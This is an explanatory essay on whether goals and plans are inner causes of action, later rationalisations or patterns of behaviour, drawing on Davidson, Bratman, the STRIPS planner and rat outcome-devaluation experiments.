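# Are goals and plans inner causes of behaviour, explanations made up afterwards, or tools for acting?

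## What is in dispute when we say that someone had a goal or a plan?

People explain one another's behaviour by naming goals and plans: he is saving for a house, she went out to post a letter. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what such a statement reports. It might name something inside the person that produced the behaviour, tell a story that makes sense of the behaviour afterwards, or describe a pattern in what the person does. The goal or plan might also be something the person used, and changed, while acting. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a similar division in AI research between those who infer a system's goals from what it does and those who search for them in its internal states.

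An example illustrates most of the disagreement. A woman leaves home to post a letter. She finds the post office shut, notices the baker's next door, buys a loaf and walks back. That evening a neighbour asks why she went out, and she says, sincerely, that she went out for bread.

### The terms

A goal is an outcome that an agent's behaviour is for, whatever turns out to make that so. Most people would say that the woman's goal when she set out was to post the letter. A plan is an ordered set of steps meant to reach a goal. Hers was to walk to the post office, buy a stamp and hand over the letter. Plans can be partial, as hers was, since it didn't include what to do if the door was locked. She could have kept her plan in her head or written it on the back of an envelope.

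An intention differs from a desire in being a settled commitment to do something. People have many desires that they never act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of someone who wants clean teeth and believes that this takes a trip to the dentist, but does not set off until she intends to go. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) similarly distinguishes goals from desires and habits. A goal steers behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve the outcome, whereas a desire may have no effect on behaviour, and a habit affects behaviour but need not be rational.

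The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three meanings of "intention": an intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and acting intentionally. The woman's walk includes all three. At breakfast she intends to post the letter later. She crosses the road with the intention of posting it. She also buys the bread intentionally, although at breakfast she had no intention of buying any, so an intentional act does not need a plan made in advance.

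A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. An agent may act on only some of the reasons for an act. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, imagines a man who buys lilies to cheer up a friend. She likes lilies, and she also appreciates being given flowers of any kind. Either fact would justify the purchase, but perhaps only one explains it. Similarly, an empty bread bin was a reason for the woman to go out, whether or not she went out for that reason.

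A representation is an inner or outer state that stands for something and that an agent can use when that thing is absent. The woman's memory of where the post office is would be one example, and a shopping list would be another. Ascription is attributing a mental state to oneself, another person or a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* lists ascription, prediction and explanation as separate capacities. When the woman answers her neighbour, she ascribes a goal to herself.

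### Four views of one walk

On the inner-cause view, goals and plans are states inside the agent that exist before the action and help to produce it. Kalis (2019), in *No Intentions in the Brain*, describes this view in order to criticise it. In her example, a person arrives at work with the inner representation "make coffee", which causes the walk to the kitchen but leaves the particular movements open. Donald Davidson gave the view its best-known philosophical defence, and some scientists build it into their definitions. *GOALIATH*, a psychological theory of goal-directed behaviour, quotes a definition of goals as internal representations of desired states. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* calls an action goal-directed only if the agent knows what it will bring about in the circumstances and selects it by means of an inner representation of that outcome. Accepting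 the second requirement means accepting much of the inner-cause view. In the case of the woman with the letter, the view is that a state with the content "post the letter" was in her before she opened her front door, and that it moved her down the street. At the post office a new state, "buy bread", replaced it. What she told the neighbour is then true only of the last few minutes of the outing.

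The rationalisation view is that the goals and reasons agents report are largely made up after the action and did not produce it. On this view, the remark about bread is typical. If the neighbour had met the woman at the gate on her way out, "I'm off to post a letter" might have been no better an explanation, because she may go out every morning from habit and simply have taken the letter with her. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes rationalisation as the reverse of rational action. A rational agent works out what to do from beliefs and desires, whereas someone who rationalises acts first and then concocts the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational. (*When Rituals Fail* notes that psychologists also use the word more broadly, for justifications that reconcile what people expected with what happened.) Confabulation is sincerely giving a false or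 ungrounded explanation. Cushman himself does not hold the rationalisation view in its sweeping form, since he counts reasoning among the real influences on behaviour, along with habit, instinct and social norms.

On the interpretation view, best known from Daniel Dennett, to have a goal is to behave in a way that ascribing the goal explains and predicts well. The woman was out to post a letter because that hypothesis explains why she carried a letter, turned towards the post office and tried the door. The hypothesis that she was out for bread fits the first half of the walk badly, since it leaves the letter unexplained. MacDermott and colleagues give a formal version of this view, which Rajcic and Søgaard discuss. A decision is goal-directed with respect to a utility function (a score for outcomes) to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming that it optimises that function. Random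 choices get the lowest value and uniquely optimal ones the highest.

Kalis defends a related view. She holds that a man intends to go to a party if he shows a certain pattern over time, which includes preparing for it, making no conflicting appointments, looking forward to it and answering questions about it in the right way. No single element is essential. She rejects the label "interpretivism" because she thinks the pattern is there whether or not anyone recognises it. She also denies that the intention is an inner state that could cause anything.

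On the tool view, goals and plans are resources that an agent uses, together with its surroundings, and revises while acting. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made the best-known case for this view of plans. The plan got the woman to the right street with a purse in her pocket. After that, the locked door and the baker's window influenced what she did next as much as anything she had decided at breakfast. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives a similar example. Someone cycling to meet a friend gets a flat tyre, and mending it becomes the immediate goal. The bicycle, until then just a way of getting across town, becomes a mechanism whose parts matter. On this view, the question "What was she really out for?" may have no single answer that covers the woman's whole walk.

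The tool view and the inner-cause view can overlap, since a tool can be in the head and using it can have effects. They disagree about whether a plan specifies the action, leaving the agent only to carry it out, or is one of several things the agent works with while the action takes shape. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) takes a position between theories that explain thought by inner representations and theories that do without them. It proposes that an agent does represent its experience, but in a way that depends on its goals.

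### False reports and missing inner items

People who doubt that goals are inner causes of behaviour often make two claims at once, though either could be true without the other. The first is a psychological claim that the reasons people report are often false. The second is a claim about what goals are, namely patterns in behaviour with no separate thing inside the person behind them.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the classic source for the psychological claim. It reviews evidence that people may have little or no direct introspective access to their higher-order cognitive processes, where introspection means learning about one's own mental states in a way not open to an outside observer. Subjects were sometimes unaware of a stimulus that had influenced them, of their own response, or of the stimulus's effect on that response. These findings are not evidence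 against inner causes and, if anything, presuppose causes of some kind, since a person can be wrong about what moved her only if something did. For example, the woman's remark about bread could be false because an intention to post a letter had sent her out.

If having a goal is a matter of a pattern in what one does, reports of goals can still be true. A woman who says "I went to post a letter" speaks the truth when her conduct shows that pattern, even if she knows nothing about any inner machinery. She can also be wrong. Kalis points out that saying you intend to mow the lawn does not mean that you intend to.

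Part of the confusion comes from the form of everyday explanations. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) looks at the statement that someone crossed the road because she wanted to be on the other side. Like a causal explanation, the statement mentions an earlier state, but people judge it by asking whether wanting to be on the other side justifies crossing. Similarly, "because she wanted bread" can be a good justification for a walk to the shops but a false account of what led to it. Discovering that the account is false does not show that there was never anything but the justification. A satisfying explanation does not establish a cause either. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* starts from the principle that creatures with thoughts act in whatever way they expect to get them what they want, and sets out why such generalisations explain behaviour without first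 settling whether they are causal.

### Between inner design and afterthought

A plan can exist before an action and still settle very little about how the action is carried out. The woman's plan didn't specify which side of the road to walk on or what to do about a locked door. It could still guide her later conduct and coordinate her activities over time, which is the role Bratman gives to plans in *Two Faces of Intention*. So the issue is more than a choice between an action that followed a design already inside the agent and a reason the agent made up afterwards.

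Goals can be just as sketchy. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the goal of a mouse in a maze is to eat this piece of cheese, to eat any cheese, or to stave off hunger, and they argue that such goals are generally very hard to tell apart. The woman's goal might have been to post this letter, to get news to her sister by Friday, or to have half an hour out of the house. If she never had reason to distinguish these, nothing in her at breakfast may have made one of them her goal rather than the others.

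A reason that someone finds afterwards can also be correct. In another of Butterfill's cases, Ayesha kisses Tom to console him. She knows her purpose, but at first she does not know why a kiss should console him, and she has to work it out much as she would work out somebody else's behaviour. Butterfill holds that people can act for reasons they are not aware of as reasons, so the reason she works out may well be what explained the kiss. According to *Telling More Than We Can Know*, people who report correctly on their mental processes do so by applying a general theory of what causes what that happens to fit, rather than by introspection.

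A reason that appears only after an act may still be true of it, and a reason that is false of the act may still be useful. Cushman describes an infant who crawls to a drop and pulls back by instinct, not because it believes that heights are dangerous. If the infant then concludes that heights are dangerous, it attributes a false reason to its own act but gains a true belief about the world.

### Four tests

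Four questions connect the evidence to these views, and the first is whether the state was present before the act. The inner-cause view requires that it was. A detailed prior state that matches what the agent goes on to do would favour that view, while a sketchy one fits the tool view better. If there was no such state, but the agent reports one afterwards, this supports the rationalisation view. The interpretation view is compatible with any of these results, because it does not require a separate inner item. Even if the state was present, that is not enough to establish the inner-cause view, because the agent may have acted for a different reason, as when the woman wanted bread at breakfast but went out for the letter.

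That is why it matters whether changing the state changes the act. Abel and Ho describe a standard experiment that tests this, reward devaluation, in which an outcome stops being rewarding. The experimenter moves the water in a maze to a new place. If a rat with minimal training stops going to the old place, researchers take this as evidence of a goal and not just a habit. The equivalent for the woman would be a neighbour who offers at the gate to post the letter for her. If she turns back, she went out because of the letter.

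But some philosophers who reject inner causes rely on this same sort of what-if statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their example of Mary, who eats asparagus because it is healthy and not because it is delicious, in the sense that she would have eaten it without the taste but not without the health benefit. So changing an outcome's value can show what an act was for, but that result suits both the interpretation view and the inner-cause view. To separate them, we have to change the inner state itself while holding the other inner states fixed (and leaving the letter, the street and the baker's as they were), and see whether behaviour changes. If it does, that favours the inner-cause view, or a tool view that puts the plan in the head. If behaviour stays orderly but no single state controls it, that favours the interpretation view. If changing the reason the agent reports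 makes no difference to the act, that is what the rationalisation view predicts.

The dispute also concerns how the state changes when circumstances change. Butterfill gives a common criterion for purposive action: the agent has a goal, the goal might lead to any of a range of actions, and it normally leads to the most appropriate one. A woman who keeps pushing at a locked door doesn't meet this criterion. She looks more like someone running through a routine, and there is reason to doubt any goal she later reports. If she looks for a letter box instead, she has kept her goal and changed her plan, which fits an inner cause that continues to guide the action. If her goal itself changes with what she finds in the street, that fits the tool view better. A defender of the interpretation view expects the best ascription to change whenever the pattern of behaviour does.

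The test only works where the options differ, though. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that in a maze with no cheese, no route is better than another, so an observer cannot tell a mouse searching for cheese from one wandering about.

The last test is whether the agent's own account matches the results of the other tests. Frequent mismatches support the rationalisation view as a claim about reports, but leave open whether other inner states produced the act. A match gives the inner-cause view only some support, because anyone who saw the letter in the woman's hand would also have said that she was going to post it. There is reason to think she knew her goal by introspection only if her account matches the other tests better than a well-informed observer's does. On the interpretation view, her account is one more piece of behaviour that the ascribed goal has to fit. If the tool view is right, her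 account should depend on when she is asked, because her goal changes in the meantime. At the gate she would have mentioned the letter, but by evening she describes the whole walk as if she had always had the goal she ended with.

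## How could a goal or plan inside an agent cause its actions?

The man who bought lilies for his friend had two good reasons but may have acted on only one. Donald Davidson's defence of the inner-cause view, first published in a 1963 essay and reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001), starts from cases like this. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers at that time were convinced that a reason for acting could not be a cause of anything, and Davidson did most to change their minds.

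### Davidson's "because"

According to Davidson, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind (a desire, a sense of duty, even a passing urge) and believes that what he is doing is an action of that kind. Davidson calls this pair a primary reason. It explains the action only under some descriptions. Suppose a man flips a switch, turning on the light and unknowingly alerting a prowler. Davidson holds that these are all descriptions of one action. The man's wish for light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler.

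A primary reason shows what the agent saw in the action, and so justifies it at least a little, but it may not be the reason he acted on. In one of Davidson's examples, someone poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Either desire, together with the belief that the poison will work, makes sense of the deed. Suppose the poisoner did it because he wanted Charles out of the way. Something other than fit with the deed must then distinguish that motive from the kinder one. Davidson's answer is that the reason the poisoner acted on caused the action and the other did not.

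Davidson offers causation as the best account of the word "because" as long as nobody has a satisfactory alternative, so his argument is not a proof. Philosophers now call the demand for an alternative "Davidson's Challenge".

Much of the essay deals with objections that would rule out causation from the start. A. I. Melden held that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, but a driver who raises his arm isn't intentionally signalling a turn unless he wants to signal one. Davidson replies that how we describe two things doesn't settle whether one caused the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with sunburn: we only call a burn a sunburn if the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are still separate. Others objected that wants and beliefs are states, whereas causes are events. But a structural defect can cause a bridge to collapse, and a suitable event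 usually occurs as well, such as the driver noticing his turn coming up.

Davidson also does not need a law that connects wants with actions. He imagines a hurricane, reported in one newspaper, that causes a catastrophe, reported in another the next day. The laws that would let us predict the damage precisely are not stated in terms of hurricanes, catastrophes or newspapers. Similarly, the laws behind an action may be neurological or physical.

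Given this last reply, Davidson's position requires a cause whenever someone acts for a reason, but not a separate item in the head that spells out the goal. In 1963 he even denied that "intention" names any state. He thought that saying James went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother just describes James's action more fully. He later changed his mind and regarded intending as the basic notion.

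### Must "because" name a producing cause?

Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, argues that Gilbert Ryle had what he needed to answer Davidson's Challenge as early as 1949. Ryle compared two explanations of a broken pane of glass. "It broke because a stone hit it" identifies the event that caused the break, while "It broke when the stone hit it because it was brittle" describes the glass. Ryle thought that explanations by belief are like the second. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel as if it were so, and the action we are explaining manifests one of those dispositions.

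Curry accepts that a person's action depends on her belief, in that she would not have acted as she did without it. He denies that everyday explanations also treat the belief as part of a mechanism that produced the action.

Davidson's problem of the two motives then comes back. In Curry's example, Patrick walks to the fridge for a bottle of Soylent, a meal-replacement drink that he believes is both filling and delicious. If he goes because it is filling, what rules out his belief that it is delicious as part of the explanation? Curry answers that we have described the action in too little detail. Patrick walked to the fridge hungrily, not gluttonously, and a hungry walk manifests only the belief that the drink is filling.

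That may only move the problem. A hungry walk and a gluttonous one can look and sound exactly alike, as Curry grants, and a follower of Davidson will ask what makes this walk a hungry one if hunger did not set it off. Curry can point to the rest of the pattern, including what Patrick would have done if he had just eaten. Such what-ifs usually pick out the right reason, but they are less reliable when the person has a backup reason. If the woman from the previous section would have gone out for bread had there been no letter to post, her going out did not depend on the letter, although the letter was why she went. A follower of Ryle could reply that the walk for bread would have been a different action. Still, the case is easier to explain if a reason is a cause that produces the action.

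Curry also draws on experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo on how people use these explanations. People explaining accidental behaviour tended to consider both whether the effect depended on the cause and whether the cause transmitted something to it, but for intentional behaviour they considered only dependence. When an effect depended on two agents who both acted intentionally, participants gave them very similar ratings as causes, even though one had transmitted nothing to the effect. Curry finds that psychologists who assume ordinary people think of beliefs as causes that produce behaviour tend to cite Davidson rather than data.

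All this concerns what ordinary people mean and leaves open what happens inside Patrick. Curry allows that Davidson's conclusion may be true even though the argument for it fails. Believing that Soylent is tasty includes a tendency to feel an urge for it, and that urge could make Patrick walk to the fridge.

### The nervous climber

Even if the reason for an action must be among its causes, being caused by a fitting reason isn't enough to make behaviour intentional. Davidson himself gave the best-known counterexample. A climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go, and they caused his grip to loosen, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

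The case also bears on whether experiments could settle the question. If an experiment could have removed the climber's want, he would have held on, just as the inner-cause view predicts. But it would still be wrong to say that he opened his hand in order to save himself.

In another of Davidson's cases, which he credits to Daniel Bennett, the deviation comes after the action. A man shoots at someone and misses widely, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The man fired intentionally, but it is doubtful that he killed intentionally. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser proposed a fairly natural remedy, which is that an agent brings about an outcome intentionally only if it happens roughly as he planned. The gunman did not plan a stampede, so by this condition he did not kill intentionally.

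The climber's case is harder because the problem arises between his mental state and the movement of his hand. Mele suggests that forming the intention must be the proximate cause of the action, with no attack of nervousness in between. But nerve signals, at least, always come between an intention and a hand movement, so we need a way to tell which links are harmless. Adding another mental state doesn't obviously help either. Suppose the climber's belief and desire first make him want to loosen his hold. Davidson points out that this new desire might also loosen it by making him nervous.

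More promising replies appeal to whether the movement responds to circumstances. A climber who was letting go on purpose would have released the rope differently if it had been stickier, and would have changed what he was doing if he had realised that a safety latch fastened it to his hips. The unnerved climber's hand would have opened in the same way regardless. Harry Frankfurt similarly argues that a movement is an action because the agent guides it while it is happening, not because of the causes that came before it. More recently, some philosophers have tried to explain the difference in terms of attention or the fine control of movement.

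According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the problem of deviant causal chains, although some argue that rival theories have parallel problems. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action, and Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, thinks he was right to refuse. Luca Ferrero, in *Intention*, a chapter on Davidson, suggests that this failure need not damage Davidson's own view, because the difference between deviant and normal causation concerns rationality, which Davidson never expected to reduce to causal laws. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013) argues instead that we should abandon causal theories and start from the agent's control.

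The climber example is a good objection to defining intentional action as movement caused by the right beliefs and desires, but a poor objection to the claim that reasons are causes, because it works only if the climber's desire caused his hand to open. It also shows that for a movement to be intentional, the goal must keep influencing the movement after setting it off.

### A loop for hammering a nail

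Three years before Davidson's essay, *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960) had described a mechanism that does this. Most psychologists at the time studied the links between stimulus and response and left out what came in between. Miller, Galanter and Pribram wanted to know how "an organism's internal representation of its universe" (quoted in Bloom) controls what it does. They proposed a loop as the basic unit of behaviour, in place of the reflex arc, in which a stimulus triggers a response.

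The loop is called TOTE, for test-operate-test-exit. The agent tests whether things are as they should be. If they are not, it acts to change them and tests again. Once the test succeeds, the agent leaves the loop and moves on.

Hammering a nail shows how the loops fit together. The outer test is whether the head of the nail is flush with the wood. If it sticks up, the carpenter hammers, which consists of two smaller loops. In one, he tests whether the hammer is up, and raises it until it is. In the other, he brings it down until it has struck. Then he checks the nail again, and repeats the hammering until the nail is flush. The plan doesn't fix the number of blows, which might be three in soft pine and ten in oak, and the carpenter doesn't have to know it in advance.

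For Miller and colleagues, a plan is a hierarchy of such units that controls the order in which an organism does things. The goal is the standard that the test applies. If we changed the standard so that the nail had to stick out a centimetre from the wood, the same carpenter with the same hammer would stop sooner. This is a clear sense in which a goal can be an inner cause. It also distinguishes the carpenter from the climber, because the carpenter keeps hammering or stops depending on how the nail compares with the standard, and no such comparison regulates the opening of the climber's hand.

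A thermostat also compares the temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off, but few people would say it acts for reasons. So correcting errors is at most part of what it takes to act on a goal. The hammering example also assumes that the carpenter already knows what to do about a nail that sticks up, so it doesn't explain how an agent puts together a sequence of steps it has never used.

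### Working out the steps beforehand

In 1971, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published a planning program called STRIPS. They worked at the Stanford Research Institute, which was building a mobile robot called Shakey. STRIPS represents the world as a list of statements. It describes each possible action by its preconditions (what must be true before the robot can do it), a delete list (the statements that stop being true when it does) and an add list (the statements that become true). Any statement on neither list stays as it was, so the programmer doesn't have to state that moving a box leaves the colour of the walls unchanged.

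Suppose that the robot is in room A, a box is in room B, the robot's gripper is empty and the door between the rooms is open. The goal is to have the box in room A. (Shakey really pushed its boxes, but a gripper makes the steps easier to follow.)

| Step | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Go from A to B | Robot in A; door open | Robot in A | Robot in B |
| 2. Grip the box | Robot in B; box in B; gripper empty | Gripper empty | Holding box |
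| 3. Carry the box from B to A | Robot in B; holding box; door open | Robot in B; box in B | Robot in A; box in A |

Before the robot moves, the program plans these steps by reasoning back from the goal. "Box in A" isn't on the list of facts, so the program looks for an action that would add it, and finds carrying. Carrying requires the robot to be holding the box, which gripping would add. Gripping requires the robot to be in room B, which going there would add. The preconditions for going there are already true, so the plan can start there. The program then works forwards. After step 1 the list would have the robot in B, after step 2 it would have the robot holding the box, and after step 3 it would include "box in A".

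A plan like this meets the main requirements of the inner-cause view. It exists before the action, it represents things that are not yet true, and changing it changes what the robot does. If an engineer deleted step 2, the robot would roll into room B and come back without the box. There is nothing mysterious, then, about a plan causing behaviour, but that engineers could build such a robot does not show that people work the same way.

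The example also assumes that nothing changes unless the robot changes it. If someone shuts the door after step 1, the list of facts is wrong and step 3 will fail. Fikes, Nilsson and Peter Hart soon added a program that monitored the plan as the robot carried it out and could skip steps that had become unnecessary or repeat steps that had failed. Critics of planning models later argued that such repairs do not go far enough.

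### Plans with gaps

According to Michael Bratman's planning theory, people need plans even though they seldom work out every step before they start. Intentions help them act when they have limited time to think, and help them fit what they do today to what they will do next week.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who can take one holiday a year has narrowed the choice to Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach and finds them equally attractive. More thought about their merits may never break the tie, but forming an intention to go to Daytona Beach does. That intention is partial, since it leaves open how long to stay, where to sleep and how to get there. To settle these questions, the person has to form further intentions, which raise smaller questions. The intention also rules out accepting an invitation to spend the same week in Poughkeepsie, whereas someone who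 merely wants to go to Daytona Beach can reasonably want the other holiday too. Having formed the intention, the person tends not to reconsider it, because there is no point in booking a hotel for a trip they expect to call off.

People who intend things are also open to particular kinds of criticism. Russell (2021) gives examples in *The Myth of a State of Intending*. Anna intends to be in Vancouver by midnight and believes that the next flight is the only way to get there, but does not intend to take it. Bill intends to meet Carla on the west side of town and Dan on the east side, but believes he can't do both. Ellie has decided to buy the blue dress and then, for no reason, starts deciding again. All three seem irrational. The usual explanation, which Russell rejects, is that intentions are mental states with their own rules.

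Bratman's theory of inner plans doesn't require a plan to specify every step in advance. A traveller's intention to go to Daytona Beach affects what she does largely by shaping what she thinks about next, which options she takes seriously and which questions she treats as closed. A plan can work this way even if the final action looks nothing like what she imagined when she made it. She will tend not to reconsider the plan, but a hurricane warning would be a good reason to do so.

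Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned much of this into logic in 1990, in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*. The choice is among the courses that events might take, as far as the agent believes. The agent selects some of these, and its goals are whatever is true in all of the ones it has selected. Bill therefore can't have both meetings as goals, because no course of events that he believes possible contains both. The commitment concerns what happens to a goal over time. An agent x has a *persistent* goal that p when:

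GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

An agent has a persistent goal p if it has chosen that p will be true later, believes that p is not true now, and will not give up the goal until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. An agent intends an action if it has the persistent goal of having done the action after believing it was just about to do it. This belief condition excludes doing the action unknowingly.

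The definition also separates what an agent intends from what it merely expects. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled, and believes it will hurt, has chosen a future that includes pain. But he is not committed to the pain, so if the dentist tells him it won't hurt after all, he won't seek pain some other way.

Taken literally, the definition describes a fanatic, who never drops a goal merely because it is no longer worthwhile. Cohen and Levesque therefore allow a commitment to depend on a further belief. The woman might intend to post her letter only as long as she believes her sister hasn't heard the news. The logic doesn't specify how an agent stays committed. A robot could do it by storing a list. A supporter of the interpretation view could accept the whole definition and treat the agent's beliefs and goals as patterns in its behaviour.

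### Does coordination need a state of intending?

Russell argues that it does not. He first explains Anna's mistake without special rules for intentions, drawing on Joseph Raz, Niko Kolodny and Sergio Tenenbaum. If she has decisive reason to be in Vancouver by midnight, and decisive reason to believe that only the next flight will get her there, she has decisive reason to take that flight. Her mistake is to ignore that reason. This explanation works well if Anna was right to want to be in Vancouver. But if the trip was a silly idea from the start, she may have no good reason to take the flight, and it still seems incoherent to intend to get there while ignoring the only way to do so. Defenders of Bratman can say that their rule covers that case too.

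Intentions affect behaviour. Frank, who intends to order dinner in, is more likely to be thinking about restaurants than if he merely wanted to order in. Gertrude, who intends to go swimming, puts her book away. Russell suggests that an intention is an action in its early stages, rather than, as is natural to suppose, an inner state that causes such behaviour. On his account, a woman who is buying flour in order to bake bread is already engaged in the intentional action of baking bread. We say that she "intends to bake" because she is still preparing, and that she "is baking" once she kneads the dough. Choosing a restaurant and putting a book away are also preparations. On this account, people who intend to do something prepare more because intending consists in preparing.

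Russell says that buying flour is part of baking bread because the woman is exercising her knowledge of how to bake bread when she buys it. He considers the objection that know-how is itself a mental state, so that he has reintroduced the state of intending under another name. He replies that people know how to do many things they have no intention of doing, and that exercising know-how is not a state. But he leaves open what makes Gertrude's putting her book away an exercise of her knowledge of how to swim, when someone else might make exactly the same movements with no thought of swimming. This question is close to Davidson's about the two motives, and Davidson would answer both the same way.

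Russell claims that his account has another advantage, which is that it distinguishes forming an intention from manipulating oneself. If Isabella takes a slow-acting sleeping pill in the morning to make sure that she naps at noon, she manipulates her later self. Forming an intention isn't like that, but the difference is hard to see if an intention is a state we set up now to control what we do later. One possible reply is that the pill works whether or not Isabella still thinks at noon that a nap is a good idea, whereas an intention of Bratman's kind works through her later thinking, and she drops it if she finds good reason to.

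The hardest case for Russell is a long gap in which nothing happens. Someone decides in January to bake a cake for a birthday in June, and in March she is asleep. She isn't preparing to bake or avoiding anything that would conflict with baking, but most people would say that she still intends to bake the cake. Russell can reply that actions can include pauses, and that a man who stops writing a letter to make a snack is, in a broad sense, still writing it. But something during the pause has to make it true that he will come back to the letter. One explanation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that he goes on representing himself as writing it, and that this representation guides what he does. If so, there is a state inside him after all, and researchers can look for such a state in the laboratory, in the interval between a decision and the action.

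## What evidence is there of goals and plans at work before an action?

A hungry rat that gets food for pressing a lever soon presses it often. It might press because it expects food, or the sight of the lever might have come to trigger pressing without any expectation. As long as the rat still wants the food, both explanations predict the same behaviour, so the pressing alone does not show that the rat has a goal.

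### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two explanations by making the food unpleasant. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. Away from the lever, they then taught one group to dislike the food it had pressed for, and a control group to dislike the free food. (The usual method is to pair the food with an injection that makes rats sick.) Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but no food. The rats that had learned to dislike the food they had pressed for pressed less than the control rats.

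The food had to be withheld in the final test because, if each press had produced the nasty food, a rat could have learned to stop from the bad results, which takes no goal. Without any food, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now disgusting. The control group shows that illness didn't simply make the rats sluggish, since the control rats had an aversion too, and a later check confirmed that it was about as strong.

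This procedure, outcome devaluation, is the same as the reward devaluation described in the first section, and it meets two of the tests set out there. Both groups had the same lever and received no food, so the difference in their pressing came from something already in the rats, and changing it changed what they did. The result also fits the interpretation view, but the pattern of pressing depends on something the rat has stored, which can be quite specific. In related experiments, thirsty rats learned several responses whose outcomes differed only in a minor flavour, and they later favoured the responses that led to the flavour that had not been devalued. A stored link between pressing and a taste, plus a dislike of the taste, would be enough to explain these results, so they don't show that a rat pictures a pellet.

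The effect also appears when animals are full rather than ill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, a 2026 paper, experimenters let mice fill up for 45 minutes on one of two flavours of a nutritional drink, then tested them at the lever without reward. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on the other.

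### When the goal stops mattering

Adams then varied the amount of training, in an experiment described in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011). Some rats made 100 rewarded presses before he devalued the food, and others made 500. In the test, the first group pressed less, but the second pressed as much as rats whose food was still good. Psychologists call the second group's behaviour a habit, an action that a situation sets off whether or not the agent currently values the result.

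*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) explains the difference in terms of reinforcement learning, the theory of how agents learn from reward. A habitual system keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action has brought and tends to choose actions with high estimates. The estimate for pressing the lever stays high after the food has been spoiled, because the rat hasn't yet pressed and received the spoiled food. A planning system learns what leads to what and works out the value of an action from its expected results. This takes more computation, but the value it gives to pressing changes as soon as the value of the food does.

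Whether a goal or a habit guides an action depends on more than repetition. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that could earn food by pressing a lever only while a tone was playing. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards, they still pressed less once the food made them ill. With other procedures, rats form habits after about 360 rewards. The predictability of the reward seemed to matter, since rats formed a habit when they earned food during every tone but not when they earned it during only half the tones. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is no longer in doubt.

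Having a choice during training matters too, at least for children. Klossek and colleagues had 42 three- and four-year-olds touch a red or a green butterfly on a screen to play clips from two cartoons. Half the children always saw both butterflies, and the other half saw one at a time. Each child watched about ten clips from each cartoon. The experimenters then kept showing clips from one cartoon until it had presumably become dull. For the next minute, touching the butterflies did nothing. The children who had been able to choose during training mostly touched the butterfly for the fresher cartoon, but the others showed no such preference.

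Habits can also be undone. According to Bouton, unexpected rewards or a move to a different setting can make a rat that presses a lever out of habit sensitive to the value of its food again. He concludes that habit learning suppresses what the rat knows about the outcome without erasing it. If so, a rat can know that pressing brings food and still press for another reason, like the woman who wanted bread at breakfast but went out because of the letter.

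### Do people form habits as easily?

Researchers have had great trouble repeating a well-known experiment in which people behaved like the heavily trained rats. In that experiment, people who had pressed keys for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people with one day of training cut back. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to produce habits in the laboratory, two of them in attempts to replicate this experiment.

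In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) replaced the snacks with money. The 107 students pressed keys to collect pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each of which added to their pay. One group trained for one day, and the other trained for three days and did six times as many blocks of practice. A message then announced that one of the two items would now reduce their pay. Most students pressed the key for that item less, and the extra training made no detectable difference.

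Researchers disagree about how to read the earlier failures. In two of them, most participants kept pressing for the devalued snack even after a single day of training, and the researchers took this as a sign that the task creates habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it on the spot, so they might have been saving it for later, or pressing to avoid boredom. In Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' reanalysis of the data, persistence was more common among people for whom the devaluation had worked poorly. This is a good reason to be careful with the whole method, since persisting after a devaluation is evidence of a habit only if the agent has stopped wanting the outcome. The objection is weaker against the butterfly study, where both groups watched the same boring clips and only one changed its behaviour.

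A different kind of test gives a similar result. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three preregistered experiments in which pressing a key stopped raising the chance of a reward. People with three days of practice reduced their pressing just as much as people with less practice.

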